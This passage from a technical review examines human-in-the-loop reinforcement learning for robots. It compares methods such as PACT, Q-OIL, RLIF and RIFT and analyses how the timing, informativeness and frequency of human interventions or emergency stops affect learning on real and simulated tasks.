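HG-DAgger was ahead in the first ten minutes of training, which supports the complaint about waste. But its success rate on the knot task later fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered the data. In an experiment on the bin task, SiLRI without the imitation term did about as well in the end but took some 13 minutes longer. With the imitation weight fixed at 0.5, it learned quickly at first and then got worse as poor corrections accumulated. This suggests that imitation speeds up learning and that varying its weight prevents the later decline, although the experiment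 covered only one task on one robot.

SiLRI's weak point is that consistent behaviour isn't always good behaviour. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that had to move a sandbag. Operators normally guided the robot back to a useful path. In a second version they only steered it away from danger, which is reasonable supervision but doesn't advance the task. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while that of the paper's own method fell from 68% to 52%. This method pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the overridden one, and the pull weakens once the critic rates the policy's current action as highly as the person's.

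Zhao and colleagues also gave their operators written rules. The operator completes the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the episode time out, and steps in earlier only if the robot has gone wrong twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator gives another full demonstration. These rules are much more hands-off than ordinary supervision and are practical only where a failed attempt does no damage.

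### PACT takes credit back from mistakes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed the misread steps in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, PACT, looks for the stretch of bad behaviour before each takeover and lowers the value assigned to that behaviour.

PACT finds the bad stretch with a model of progress. Before training starts, a network learns from 20 demonstrations to predict how far through the task the robot is, assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1 in each demonstration. A bad stretch starts where predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, and ends when progress starts to rise steadily again or, failing that, just before the takeover. If the progress model works, this is a clear refinement of the fixed windows in Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning.

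The size of the correction comes from the moment of takeover, when the person's action aʰ replaces the policy's action aⁿ. A sound critic should prefer aʰ. PACT measures how far the critic gets this wrong:

A = max(Q(s,aⁿ) − Q(s,aʰ), 0).

It then subtracts A from the critic's training target on the last step of the bad stretch, and progressively less on earlier steps, down to 5% of A on the first. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.8 to pressing the jammed peg and 0.7 to lifting it. Then A is 0.1, so the target falls by 0.1 on the last bad step and by 0.005 on the first. Another term in the actor's loss moves the policy towards aʰ and away from aⁿ.

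On five real tasks with the same training pipeline, PACT raised average success from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%, and cut training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one post to another, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested each component on an insertion task. Success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the critic's correction but only to 80% without the actor's term, so most of the benefit came from reassigning credit.

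They also checked the critics by comparing the value given to each bad stretch with the return that followed. HIL-SERL's values were above the returns on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were below them on all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and its gap was larger than HIL-SERL's on four. But the returns came from episodes that a person had rescued. The policy alone would have had lower returns, so a value below the recorded return may be closer to the truth rather than an overcorrection. The comparison therefore can't establish which critic was more accurate, and the higher success rates are better evidence for the method.

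If the critic already rates lifting above pressing, A is 0 and PACT changes nothing, even if both values are far too high. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the progress model also works poorly on tasks that repeat a movement or have to go backwards before going forwards.

### Limits instead of imitation

Other methods change where the policy may search for better actions. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate critic on successful human experience and uses its values as a lower bound, so that the main critic can't undervalue what people did. It also learns which actions are close to human ones in each state. Among these actions, the policy follows the critic with no penalty for differing from the person. All other actions get a lower value than the human-like reference action, which pushes the policy back towards the human-like ones.

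The policies reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished between 91.7% and 100% on five tasks. On a cable-routing task, adding an imitation penalty inside the fence left the policy at 45% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. Each version was trained only once, but the result agrees with SiLRI's finding that constant imitation holds a policy back later on. The fence can also hold a policy back, since removing it on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time taken.

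*Res-HIL* keeps an imitation policy frozen and learns only a small adjustment to its commands. If the person moves the gripper 5 millimetres to the right where the frozen policy would have moved it 2, the adjustment should be 3 millimetres. With three cameras, the robot learned to route and plug in a cable in 100% of trials, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes, but without copying the person's corrections, success was only 20% after 30 minutes.

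Two more proposals change how the learner chooses between actions. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026), the policy imitates its own action or the one in the buffer, whichever the critic rates higher. GAINS, from Zhang and colleagues, predicts a range of possible returns for each action and chooses by the lower end of that range, because inconsistent supervisors make the outcome of the same action vary.

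These methods are hard to rank against each other. HIL-SERL succeeded every time in its creators' tests, averaged 58% in PACT's tests and reached between 0% and 16.7% in ReF-HIL's, where SiLRI also fell to between 0% and 55%. This is partly because later teams made exploration harder. Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres and left the gripper free to rotate, whereas earlier work had kept movements under 10 centimetres. Many of the later runs were also shorter, and each team knew its own method best. The results are fairly convincing evidence that plain HIL-SERL wastes information when exploration is difficult and time is short, but much weaker evidence about which remedy is best.

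### Q-OIL and its two critics

A study of real supervisors by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggested that corrections tend to help but are rarely the best actions available. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore adds a small bonus b to the reward on human-controlled steps, which makes the policy try what the person did. The task reward then determines whether the policy keeps doing it.

Q-OIL trains two critics. The task critic uses only the task reward r, and its training target is the usual one:

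r + γQ_task(s′,a′).

The optimistic critic has the target

r + b·I(s) + γQ_task(s′,a′),

where I(s) is again 1 on human-controlled steps and 0 elsewhere. Its estimate of the future comes from the task critic, which never sees a bonus. The actor learns from the optimistic critic and also imitates the corrections a little, by minimising

−E[Q_opt(s,a)] − λE[log π(aʰ|s)],

where the second average covers only human-controlled steps and λ is a fixed weight of about 0.1.

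Before the first success, the task critic's values are all close to 0, so even a small bonus is enough to make the person's action look best. Later the bonus matters much less. In most experiments the bonus, b, was 0.025. If the policy's own action leads to success in ten steps, its value is 0.90, and the bonus can make up for a correction that takes nearly three steps longer, but not one that takes ten steps longer.

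The second critic is meant to stop the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. Suppose a single critic learned from the task reward and the bonus together, using its own estimates of future value. In the peg episode, the person controls ten steps. Once the policy starts to copy those actions, the ten bonuses add b(1 + γ + … + γ⁹), or 9.56b, to the value of lifting the peg at step 30. Training passes this back one step, so pressing the peg against the rim at step 29 gains 9.47b. That is 0.24 with b = 0.025, but 4.7 with b = 0.5, almost five times the reward for finishing the task. Jamming the peg becomes attractive because it leads to the states where people give bonuses. Peng and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded the person's actions with +1.

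With two critics, step 29 gains nothing. The person wasn't in control, so there is no bonus at that step, and the value of the next state comes from the task critic. Lifting the peg at step 30 gains b once instead of 9.56 times.

Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated this on a 20-by-20 grid, where a learner had to walk to a fixed goal with occasional help from an unreliable expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the learner had visited, and the policy got stuck. With two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal and the policy reached it.

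They then varied b from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks, with a simulated supervisor. With separate critics, average success was stable across this range. With a single critic, average success fell as b grew, and training failed at high values, as one would expect from the arithmetic for the peg. Setting b to 0 removes the optimism and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections. That method never completed a two-armed bag-packing task on a real robot, while Q-OIL, with b = 0.1, completed it in half of the trials.

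The ablation is good evidence that the second critic helps and that b doesn't need careful tuning, but weaker evidence that the guidance leaves no lasting bias. Teegavarapu and colleagues argued that the bonus fades because bonus steps become a smaller share of the buffer as interventions stop, but that share falls slowly. If people control 20% of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, bonus steps still make up 10% of the buffer. The imitation term doesn't fade at all because its weight is fixed, although that weight, 0.1, is far below the equal weighting that hurt ReF-HIL. Even with separate critics, a neural network can also give some of the bonus to states that merely resemble those where the person took over, as states just before a takeover often do.

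### The cost of a success signal

All of these methods need someone to tell the learner when it has succeeded. HIL-SERL uses success detectors, which needed only five minutes of data collection and classified more than 95% of test examples correctly. But small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector mistook just 1% of ordinary images for success, 63% of failed 100-step episodes would contain a false reward. Zhao and colleagues found that detectors with 95% precision after initial training could still make many mistakes once the robot started learning. Their operators corrected these mistakes with a foot pedal, and the detector kept retraining on the corrections, so the operators had to supervise the reward as well as the robot.

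A detector can also be right about the outcome but miss how the policy achieved it. One task in *Res-HIL* was to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of trials by that standard and in 100% if pushing counted as success. A detector that checks only whether the lid is fitted would count both methods as successes. A supervisor may take over whenever the policy starts to push, but HIL-SERL has no penalty that would teach the policy to avoid those takeovers.

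Some tasks have no clear moment of success. Mo and colleagues found that policies tended to do better on tasks where success was easy to see, such as pressing a bell, than on tasks with more variable outcomes. A success detector trained on images would help with a task like RLIF's cloth unfolding, but someone would still have to decide how flat the cloth must be to count as a success.

Methods that left out the task reward did much worse in Mo and colleagues' own tests. HACO, an earlier method that learns from interventions and ignores that reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of trials on their three tasks. When they removed reinforcement learning from OHP-RL and kept only its preference for the person's actions, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. But these are only two ways of doing without the reward, and Mo and colleagues didn't test RLIF or RIFT, so a better-designed penalty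 or a good prior policy might have been able to replace it.

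## How the gain depends on the informativeness of interventions

Without a task reward, a policy can learn about the task only from the supervisor and from what it started with. By the geometric argument, signal-only learning should work well when few policies can avoid interventions, and a prior policy should matter more when many can. Two groups tested this in simulation. Luo and colleagues varied when their supervisor took over and how well it judged the policy's actions. Pronovost and colleagues varied how bad an action had to be before their supervisor stopped the episode.

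### Random and well-timed takeovers

The simplest way to make the timing of interventions uninformative is to randomize it. RLIF's usual simulated supervisor takes over when the expert's action has a higher value than the policy's. The random supervisor draws the time of the next takeover from a fixed range, regardless of what the policy is doing. Luo and colleagues used the same experts and starting trajectories with both supervisors. The table gives RLIF's scores with their reported spread.

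| Task | Expert's level | Value-based timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88.47 ± 3.06 | 42.87 ± 12.86 |
| Pen | about 40% | 80.87 ± 6.01 | 34.13 ± 10.32 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.04 ± 17.59 | 28.33 ± 4.43 |
| Walker2d | about 110% | 108.99 ± 5.28 | 106.51 ± 0.47 |
| Walker2d | about 70% | 99.66 ± 5.90 | 75.62 ± 50.02 |
| Walker2d | about 20% | 102.85 ± 2.26 | 19.11 ± 24.08 |
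| Hopper | about 110% | 109.17 ± 0.16 | 93.76 ± 7.87 |
| Hopper | about 40% | 108.42 ± 0.62 | 103.90 ± 10.28 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.01 ± 0.64 | 75.12 ± 28.95 |

With the 20% walking expert, random timing cut the score from 102.85 to 19.11, a drop much larger than the spread. With the 10% pen expert, it cut the success rate from 64.04% to 28.33%, well below the 54.13% that behaviour cloning reached from the starting trajectories alone.

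With the best walking expert, however, random timing made almost no difference. When experts at about 110%, 70% and 20% took over at random on this task, RLIF scored 107, 76 and 19, closely following the expert's level. HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, scored 112.70, 69.73 and 19.66 under the same conditions. RLIF without informative timing therefore did about as well as imitation on this task.

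A likely reason is that RLIF's penalties nearly always fall on the policy's own steps and hardly ever on the expert's. So even if the timing is random, the critic at first assigns higher values to actions that resemble the expert's. The difference fades as the policy starts to act like the expert, because its own expert-like actions are then penalized too. This would make RLIF with random timing an indirect form of imitation, limited by the expert's skill.

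The hopper results don't fit this explanation as well, since a 15% expert with random timing still produced a score of 75.12. The starting data may partly explain this, because the hopper's buffer began with 50 expert trajectories, compared with only 10 for the walker.

The comparison is also confounded, because a value-based supervisor intervenes less as the policy improves, while a random one keeps intervening at the same rate. The runs therefore differed in how much the expert controlled as well as in how informative the timing of interventions was.

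With implicit Q-learning in place of RLPD, random timing did better than value-based timing for the walker on average (50.42 compared with 38.45). Its lead was much larger with the 110% expert (80.22 compared with 20.37), but value-based timing did better with the 20% expert (47.02 compared with 14.70). Implicit Q-learning stays close to the actions in its data, so it probably benefits from long stretches of control by an excellent expert, regardless of what triggered them.

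### A worse judge of when to intervene

Random timing is an extreme case, since a person usually has some idea of what good behaviour looks like but may be wrong about the details. To study this, Luo and colleagues kept the value-based rule on Walker2d but varied the training data for Q_ref, the value function that the supervisor uses to judge actions. The data came from a policy at 10%, 60% or 110% of the reference score.

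| Expert who makes the corrections | Judge at 10% | Judge at 60% | Judge at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110% | 78.90 ± 49.97 | 85.91 ± 19.31 | 108.99 ± 5.28 |
| about 40% | 38.78 ± 20.30 | 71.21 ± 21.96 | 99.66 ± 5.90 |
| about 20% | 33.55 ± 9.63 | 66.80 ± 8.22 | 102.85 ± 2.26 |

The middle expert is labeled about 40% in this test and about 70% in the main results. Its score is 99.66 ± 5.90 in both places, so these are almost certainly the same runs and one label is wrong. The trend across judges doesn't depend on which label is wrong.

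Replacing the worst judge with the best tripled the score when the expert was the 20% one. Replacing the 20% expert with the 110% expert added only about six points when the judge was the best one. This is the clearest evidence that RLIF learns mainly from the supervisor's judgement when that judgement is good. The quality of the corrections seemed to matter much more when the judge was poor, but the size of this effect is uncertain because one cell has a spread of almost 50 points.

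Random mistakes by the judge only weaken the training signal, but a judge with the wrong values makes the same mistakes every time. For example, it may intervene whenever the walker takes a long stride, because the data behind Q_ref came from a policy that fell over when it took long strides. More training then makes the walker better at avoiding them. In the geometric picture, the face of policies that minimise interventions can be small but in the wrong place.

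The results are consistent with this. With the 10% judge, the two weaker experts produced scores of 33.55 and 38.78, compared with 44.46 for behaviour cloning. The spreads overlap, so the interventions may not have made the policy worse than cloning, but they didn't help much.

### A more tolerant supervisor

Takeovers make the effect of informativeness hard to isolate, because a learner can benefit from the expert's actions even when the timing is useless. Emergency stops avoid this problem. In the experiments of Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated supervisor ended the episode whenever

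Q\*(s,π\*(s)) − Q\*(s,a) > B,

where π\* is a policy they had trained on the true task reward and Q\* is its value function. The learner never saw what π\* would have done. Unlike RLIF's simulated supervisor, this one had no built-in false alarms, and its tolerance B was a fixed number of points instead of a percentage.

On the lunar lander, Pronovost and colleagues used B = 5, 3 and 1 for supervisors of low, medium and high informativeness. The reward rules in the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation help to explain these values. The lander gains 100 points for landing safely and 10 for each leg in contact with the ground, and loses 100 for crashing and 0.3 for each frame in which the main engine fires.

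As a rough calculation, suppose the lander is just above the pad and about to collect 120 points, but hovers for one more frame. With γ = 0.99, the delay loses 1% of 120, or 1.2 points, and firing the engine loses up to 0.3, so hovering is about 1.5 points worse than landing. A supervisor with B = 1 ends the episode, while supervisors with B = 3 or B = 5 let it continue, on this frame and on every later one. An action that makes a crash unavoidable in the next few frames loses over 200 points, so all three supervisors end the episode.

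Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with a signal-only version of it, which has no pull towards the prior (ω = 0). The priors were policies of varying ability, cloned from demonstrations by π\*. In the main comparison, the prior landed successfully about half the time. Both versions ran without the supervisor at test time, and a landing counted as a success if the episode scored at least 200 points.

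The signal-only learner did well with highly informative stops and got worse as B rose. The pull towards the prior improved success rates throughout and helped most when the stops were least informative. The theory predicts this pattern.

Pronovost and colleagues used the signal-only learner's performance to gauge how much each supervisor revealed, and chose the three values of B on that basis. The signal-only learner's poor results under the low-information supervisor are therefore less surprising than they look, because they partly reflect how that supervisor was chosen. RIFT's results under the same supervisors are a better test, because choosing B this way did not guarantee that a prior would help.

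The other two tasks showed the same pattern. On Half Cheetah, RIFT earned a higher return than either the prior or the signal-only learner. The supervisors there used B = 10 for low informativeness and B = 5 for high. A tolerance of 5 points is therefore strict for the running robot but lax for the lander, because strictness depends on how many points a serious mistake loses in each task. On Bipedal Walker, where success requires 300 points, RIFT improved the prior even though the signal-only learner gained little from the same interventions.

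### What RLIF's bound allows

RLIF's own theory also implies that a more tolerant supervisor reveals less. Luo and colleagues showed in an appendix that a policy that avoids interventions as well as possible at one tolerance δ also does so at any larger δ. The set of such policies can therefore only grow as the supervisor becomes more tolerant. (The lemma itself states that the set's spread decreases with δ, but the proof establishes the opposite.)

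If the lander's supervisor takes both its expert and its reference policy to be optimal, the first term of the bound on the learned policy's shortfall is zero, leaving only δε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this remaining term is 100ε points at δ = 1, 300ε at δ = 3 and 500ε at δ = 5. For real-valued commands, ε is close to 1.

Success on the lander means a return of 200. A possible loss of 100 points would be enough to turn many successful landings into failures, and a possible loss of 500 is more than twice the return needed for success. The theorem that justifies RLIF under a strict supervisor therefore provides almost no guarantee under a tolerant one.

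This comparison is only an illustration. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, whereas the lander can gain or lose 100 points in a single step. The bound also applies to discounted returns, while the 200 points are an undiscounted total. A loose bound means only that the proof can't rule out poor performance. The evidence that signal-only learning gets worse as the tolerance rises comes from the experiments.

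### Stops only in dangerous states

A supervisor can also be uninformative because it watches only part of the task. A safety operator might ignore how a drone flies until it gets close to a wall. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with the lander by stopping it only in dangerous states, when it was descending too fast near the ground. The signal-only learner avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, while RIFT landed.

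The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic probably contributes to this failure, because once a signal-only learner can avoid every stop, only the bonus guides it. High above the ground, the lander can fire its engines in almost any pattern without being stopped, so it can collect the full bonus. Near the ground, only a narrow range of actions is safe. With nothing rewarding a landing, the learner will therefore tend to stay high up, even if it has already found a safe way down.

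The cloned prior discourages staying in the air because its demonstrations show landings. A lander that stays in the air has to depart repeatedly from the prior's usual command, and each departure adds to the penalty. The stops then only have to correct how the prior descends. They are well suited to this because they occur exactly when the descent is too fast.

A real supervisor might make hovering less attractive than this simulated one does. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress seems slow, and a lander that hovers for a minute makes no progress. A person could therefore reveal a problem with hovering that a simulated supervisor with B = 3 or B = 5 misses, because the person reacts to the whole minute while the program evaluates each frame separately.

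### Stops that come late

People take time to react, and Korkmaz and Bıyık noted that some deliberately wait for a failure they can recover from. Pronovost and colleagues therefore delayed their supervisor's stops by up to 32 steps. Increasing the delay from 0 to 32 steps reduced the signal-only learner's rate of successful landings from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%.

How long 32 steps last depends on the machine's command rate. The peg-insertion robot runs at ten commands a second, so 32 steps would take 3.2 seconds, somewhat longer than the two-second reaction time that Liu and colleagues measured for their operator.

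A likely explanation for the collapse is that the 32-step delay changes which behaviour leads to a stop. If the lander corrects a bad tilt within half a second and the stop comes after that, the penalty falls on a good action. A mistake in the last 32 steps before touchdown may bring no stop, because the episode ends before the supervisor reacts. The supervisor could then give the least feedback on the final approach, where the landing succeeds or fails. Discounting can't explain the collapse, because with γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 32 steps late still has 72% of its value when training passes it back to the original mistake.

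RIFT's 99% is impressive if the prior in this test was similar to the one in the main comparison, which succeeded about half the time. In that case, RIFT must have learned something from the late stops, since staying with the prior would have left it near 50%. The same stops misled the signal-only learner but were enough to improve a policy that could already land some of the time.

The delay also violates the theory's assumption that a stop depends on the current state and action, because a delayed stop depends instead on what happened up to 32 steps earlier. The results suggest that the argument for using a prior still holds, at least on the lander.

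### When a prior helps and when it doesn't

If the prior helps by filling in what the stops leave out, a learner should rely on it less as the stops become more informative. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by varying ω, the strength of the pull. For a given prior, the best ω fell as informativeness rose. On Half Cheetah, for example, 0.001 worked best with the strict supervisor and 0.01 with the lax one.

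If one motor command differs from the prior's by 0.5, the penalty takes 20 steps to add up to that of a stop at the lower of these two settings, but only two steps at the higher one.

The idealised theory doesn't predict this trend by itself, because in it even a tiny pull toward the prior is enough to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. In practice, the critic's errors outweigh a very weak pull, which matters little when all those policies are good but a great deal when some of them hover. A strong pull has a different drawback. It keeps the policy near the prior even when that leads to extra interventions, which are more likely to respond to real mistakes when the supervisor is informative.

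The exact value of ω wasn't critical. On the lander, performance stayed near its best as ω varied by one or two orders of magnitude. On Bipedal Walker, the best value was 0.01, and a pull 100 times as strong still worked well. This matters in real use, where nobody can measure the true return to choose the best ω.

Pronovost and colleagues also looked for cases in which RIFT fails. In the most informative of these experiments, they trained a prior from scratch on the intervention signal alone. This prior succeeded about half the time, like the cloned prior in the main comparison, but using it gave almost no benefit over learning from the signal alone.

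The prior's success rate can't explain why it is useful. The cloned policy was trained on demonstrations of landing, so it carried information that the stops didn't. The other policy was trained only on stops, so pulling the learner towards it added no new information.

Alternatively, the prior trained to avoid stops may already have avoided them about as well as it could, in which case RIFT would have had little effect even if the prior contained useful information. Reporting how often the supervisor stopped each prior at the start would help to separate the two explanations. Both could be true, and under either one it is better to start from demonstrations than from a policy already trained to avoid interventions.

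Two other failures are less surprising. With a randomly initialised network as the prior, even ω = 0.001 made the policy worse than no pull, because the learner was rewarded for meaningless behaviour. With ω = 100, the policy stayed close to a cloned prior and didn't improve. At that strength, moving one command by just 0.01 incurs a penalty of 2 points per step, twice the penalty for a stop.

### Whether the comparison is fair to RLIF

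Pronovost and colleagues call their signal-only baseline RLIF, but it uses ordinary soft actor-critic and learns only from stops. It lacks the takeovers, starting trajectories and RLPD algorithm of Luo and colleagues' system.

These differences could matter a lot. The starting trajectories carry no penalties, so they serve much the same purpose as a prior policy. A lander with ten good landings in its buffer might not learn to stay in the air. RLIF's score of 102.85 with a 20% walking expert doesn't conflict with the baseline's failures on the lander, because the walker had a very good judge and some expert data, while the lander had a tolerant supervisor and no landings in its buffer.

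The comparison is a fair test of the prior. The learners with ω = 0 and ω = 0.001 have the same supervisor and use the same algorithm, so the difference in their performance shows what the pull adds. It doesn't show that RIFT would beat the complete RLIF system. Testing that would require running both with the same demonstrations and the same takeovers.

The closest thing to such a test is the cabinet-opening experiment in which the original RLIF started well and then declined. Zhang and colleagues attributed the decline to the policy learning mainly to avoid interventions, with nothing to guide it towards the open cabinet. Their version of RLIF had the same extra buffer for interventions and the same pretrained image encoder as the competing methods. Stored corrections didn't prevent the problem, but adding success rewards and safety penalties did. This is a single task, and the remedy was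 a task reward instead of a prior, but the result makes it harder to blame the lander's failure entirely on a stripped-down baseline.

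## How the gain depends on the frequency of interventions

Most of the simulated supervisors in those experiments checked every step, for millions of steps. People can't do that, so a practical method has to keep working when interventions are rare. Published intervention rates are a poor guide to whether a method can do this, because they reflect both how much help the learner received and how much it needed.

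The expected number of interventions per step, Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a), halves if the policy spends half as much time on actions that the supervisor stops. It also halves if the supervisor overlooks half of the mistakes, and it drops to zero if a lander learns to hover where nobody stops it. A falling rate can therefore mean that the policy is better, that the supervisor is distracted, or that the policy has learned to avoid interventions without improving.

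Even attentive supervisors are inconsistent about when they intervene. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. Over half of the marks differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. If a takeover starts 3.3 seconds later but ends at the same moment, a robot that takes ten commands a second gets 33 fewer steps of human control. In a 200-step episode, that lowers the step intervention rate by 16.5 percentage points without any change in the policy.

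### Missing most of the stops

To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment has to keep the supervisor's rule the same and change only how often it leads to an intervention. Pronovost and colleagues did this with emergency stops. Each time the rule required a stop, their simulated supervisor skipped it with a fixed probability. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Warranted stops missed | Signal-only learning | RIFT |
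|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.45 ± 0.24 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| 98% | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |

RIFT did hardly any worse when stops were missing. The signal-only learner did clearly worse with 99% of stops missing than with none, but the intervals are too wide to show how its success declined in between.

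When the supervisor fails to stop some bad actions, the average penalty shrinks but stays negative and still applies only to bad actions. At a 99% miss rate, the average penalty for a bad action goes from −1 to −0.01, while a good action still gets 0. The same policies minimise interventions, so by the formal measure the supervisor is exactly as informative as one who misses none.

Even when interventions are rare, a longer mistake is more likely to trigger one. If a supervisor catches 1% of bad steps, the chance of stopping a policy that spends 50 steps in bad states is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. For 100 steps it is 63.4%. A mistake that lasts one step has only a 1% chance of being caught, so sparse supervision is much better at exposing persistent faults than brief ones.

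RIFT's objective, I + ωΨ, helps to explain its tolerance of missed stops. When the supervisor misses 99% of stops, the intervention term shrinks from I to 0.01 × I. Minimising 0.01 × I + ωΨ gives the same policy as minimising I + 100ωΨ, so the misses have the same effect as making the pull towards the prior 100 times as strong. With the usual ω of 0.001, the effective strength is 0.1. The lander had performed well over one or two orders of magnitude of ω, so a small drop in success is about what one would expect.

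The signal-only learner's main difficulty is probably noise. If the supervisor stops an action 1% of the time, the recorded penalties are −1 or 0, with an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The critic needs about 400 examples of similar actions before the standard error falls to half the size of the average. RIFT faces the same noise, but its prior term guides it at every step, including those without a stop.

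However, even a supervisor who rarely intervened could make many stops in this experiment, because training normally lasted 2.5 million steps. If 5% of those steps were bad, a supervisor who caught 1% of the bad steps would still make 1,250 stops. A robot that takes ten commands a second would need 69 hours to complete 2.5 million steps. In a 30-minute session it would complete 18,000, and the same supervisor would make about nine stops. The results are therefore good evidence that a learner can tolerate a supervisor who misses a high share of bad steps, but weak evidence that it can learn from only a handful of stops. Methods that copy corrections are better suited to learning from so few interventions, as MILE's success after 12 supervised episodes suggests.

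### Stopping too often

Pronovost and colleagues also tested the opposite error, in which the supervisor stops an episode when nothing is wrong. RIFT's success rate fell to 0.91 when 90% of otherwise successful episodes would contain a false stop, to 0.78 at 98% and to 0.61 at 99%. The signal-only learner varied between 0.38 and 0.67 without a clear trend and scored 0.59 at 99%. Pronovost and colleagues' claim that RIFT keeps a significant advantage even under extreme noise of this kind holds at 98%, but at 99% the two methods are indistinguishable.

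The 99% figure for missed stops is the chance of missing each bad step, while the 99% figure for false stops is the chance of at least one false stop in a whole episode. If the chance of a false stop is p per step, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, which reaches 99% in a 200-step episode when p is only 2.3%.

False stops harm learning mainly by cutting off data. With p at 2.3%, only 10% of good attempts reach step 100, 3% reach step 150 and 1% reach the end. If the lander touches down in the last 50 steps, the learner gets very little practice at landing. The unwarranted penalties matter less because, like the false alarms of RLIF's simulated supervisor, they don't change which policies receive the fewest interventions.

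Unlike a needless stop, a missed stop lets the episode continue, so the learner sees what happens next. For learning alone, stopping the machine too rarely is therefore better than stopping it constantly, although on a real robot a missed stop can cause damage. Needless takeovers should do less harm than needless stops, because they don't end the episode.

### Falling rates on real robots

On real robots, researchers usually report the intervention rate as an outcome. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, a two-armed wheeled robot learned small adjustments to a frozen imitation policy. This system, HiRe-MoMa, trained for 25 to 40 minutes per task with a reward for success. The share of steps under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end.

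That decline probably does reflect a better policy. One operator supervised every run without knowing which method was being trained, and stepped in when failure was close but still avoidable. In separate trials without help, success rose from 50% to 95% at placing bread on a plate and from 45% to 90% at sweeping up litter. But on a longer task, carrying bread from one table to another, the score rose only from 22.5% to 40%. If interventions became as rare there as the general figure suggests, the arm still failed often even though the operator seldom intervened. An operator who steps in only when failure is avoidable won't intervene when the arm can't reach the bread.

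The benefit of the same operator's interventions depended heavily on how the learner used them. When HG-DAgger, which only imitates the interventions, replaced reinforcement learning, success fell to 10% on the bread-placing task and 5% on the litter task, well below the frozen policy's success rates.

Other teams have tried to lower the human share by having a program give some of the help. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to recognise when a robot has stopped making progress. It estimates a value V between 0 and 1 for how close the task is to completion, then calculates the risk

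R = (1 − V) Σ ρⁱ(g − ΔVᵢ),

where ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, g is the gain expected at each step and ρ gives older steps less weight. Suppose V has been stuck at 0.4 for five steps and g is 0.02. Ignoring ρ, the risk is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. The same delay at V = 0.9 gives only 0.01, so a pause just before success is less likely to trigger help. When the risk is high enough, the program picks a promising state from past interventions and steers the robot towards it.

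*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, makes the decision to intervene part of online learning. A scheduler chooses between the learning policy and two automatic helpers. One helper steers the gripper back to a successful demonstration's path, and the other is a program that combines basic movements using the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a small penalty for using a helper and for long stretches of control. It also has to leave the policy unassisted for set periods, which get longer as the policy passes more of them. Without these periods, the scheduler could keep choosing a reliable helper and get no evidence that the policy had improved.

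The table gives averages over five tasks in each study. Failure-aware RL predicts failures and tries to recover from them, while AutoSERL bases its automatic help on one successful demonstration.

| Study | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| UniIntervene | Failure-aware RL | 77% | 24.6% |
| UniIntervene | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
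| UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene++ | AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Methods that needed less human control didn't reliably succeed more or less often. In the first study, failure-aware RL needed less human control than HIL-SERL and succeeded slightly less often. The differences in success were also small, and much smaller than the reduction in human control. Each method had 100 test trials in that study, and UniIntervene succeeded in seven more than HIL-SERL, which could be partly luck.

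None of these comparisons varies frequency alone, because each automatic system also changes when help comes, who gives it and what the robot does during it. For example, Deng and colleagues removed the stored recovery targets on two tasks without changing the trigger's accuracy. Human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1% of steps, and success fell from 95% to 85%. Better recoveries can therefore lower the intervention rate even if the trigger is no better at detecting trouble.

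Intervention rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. In two studies from the same university that used the same model of robot arm, HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of whiteboard-wiping trials. Yet people controlled 30.5% of its training steps in the first study and 63.11% in the second.

### Less human control with as much help

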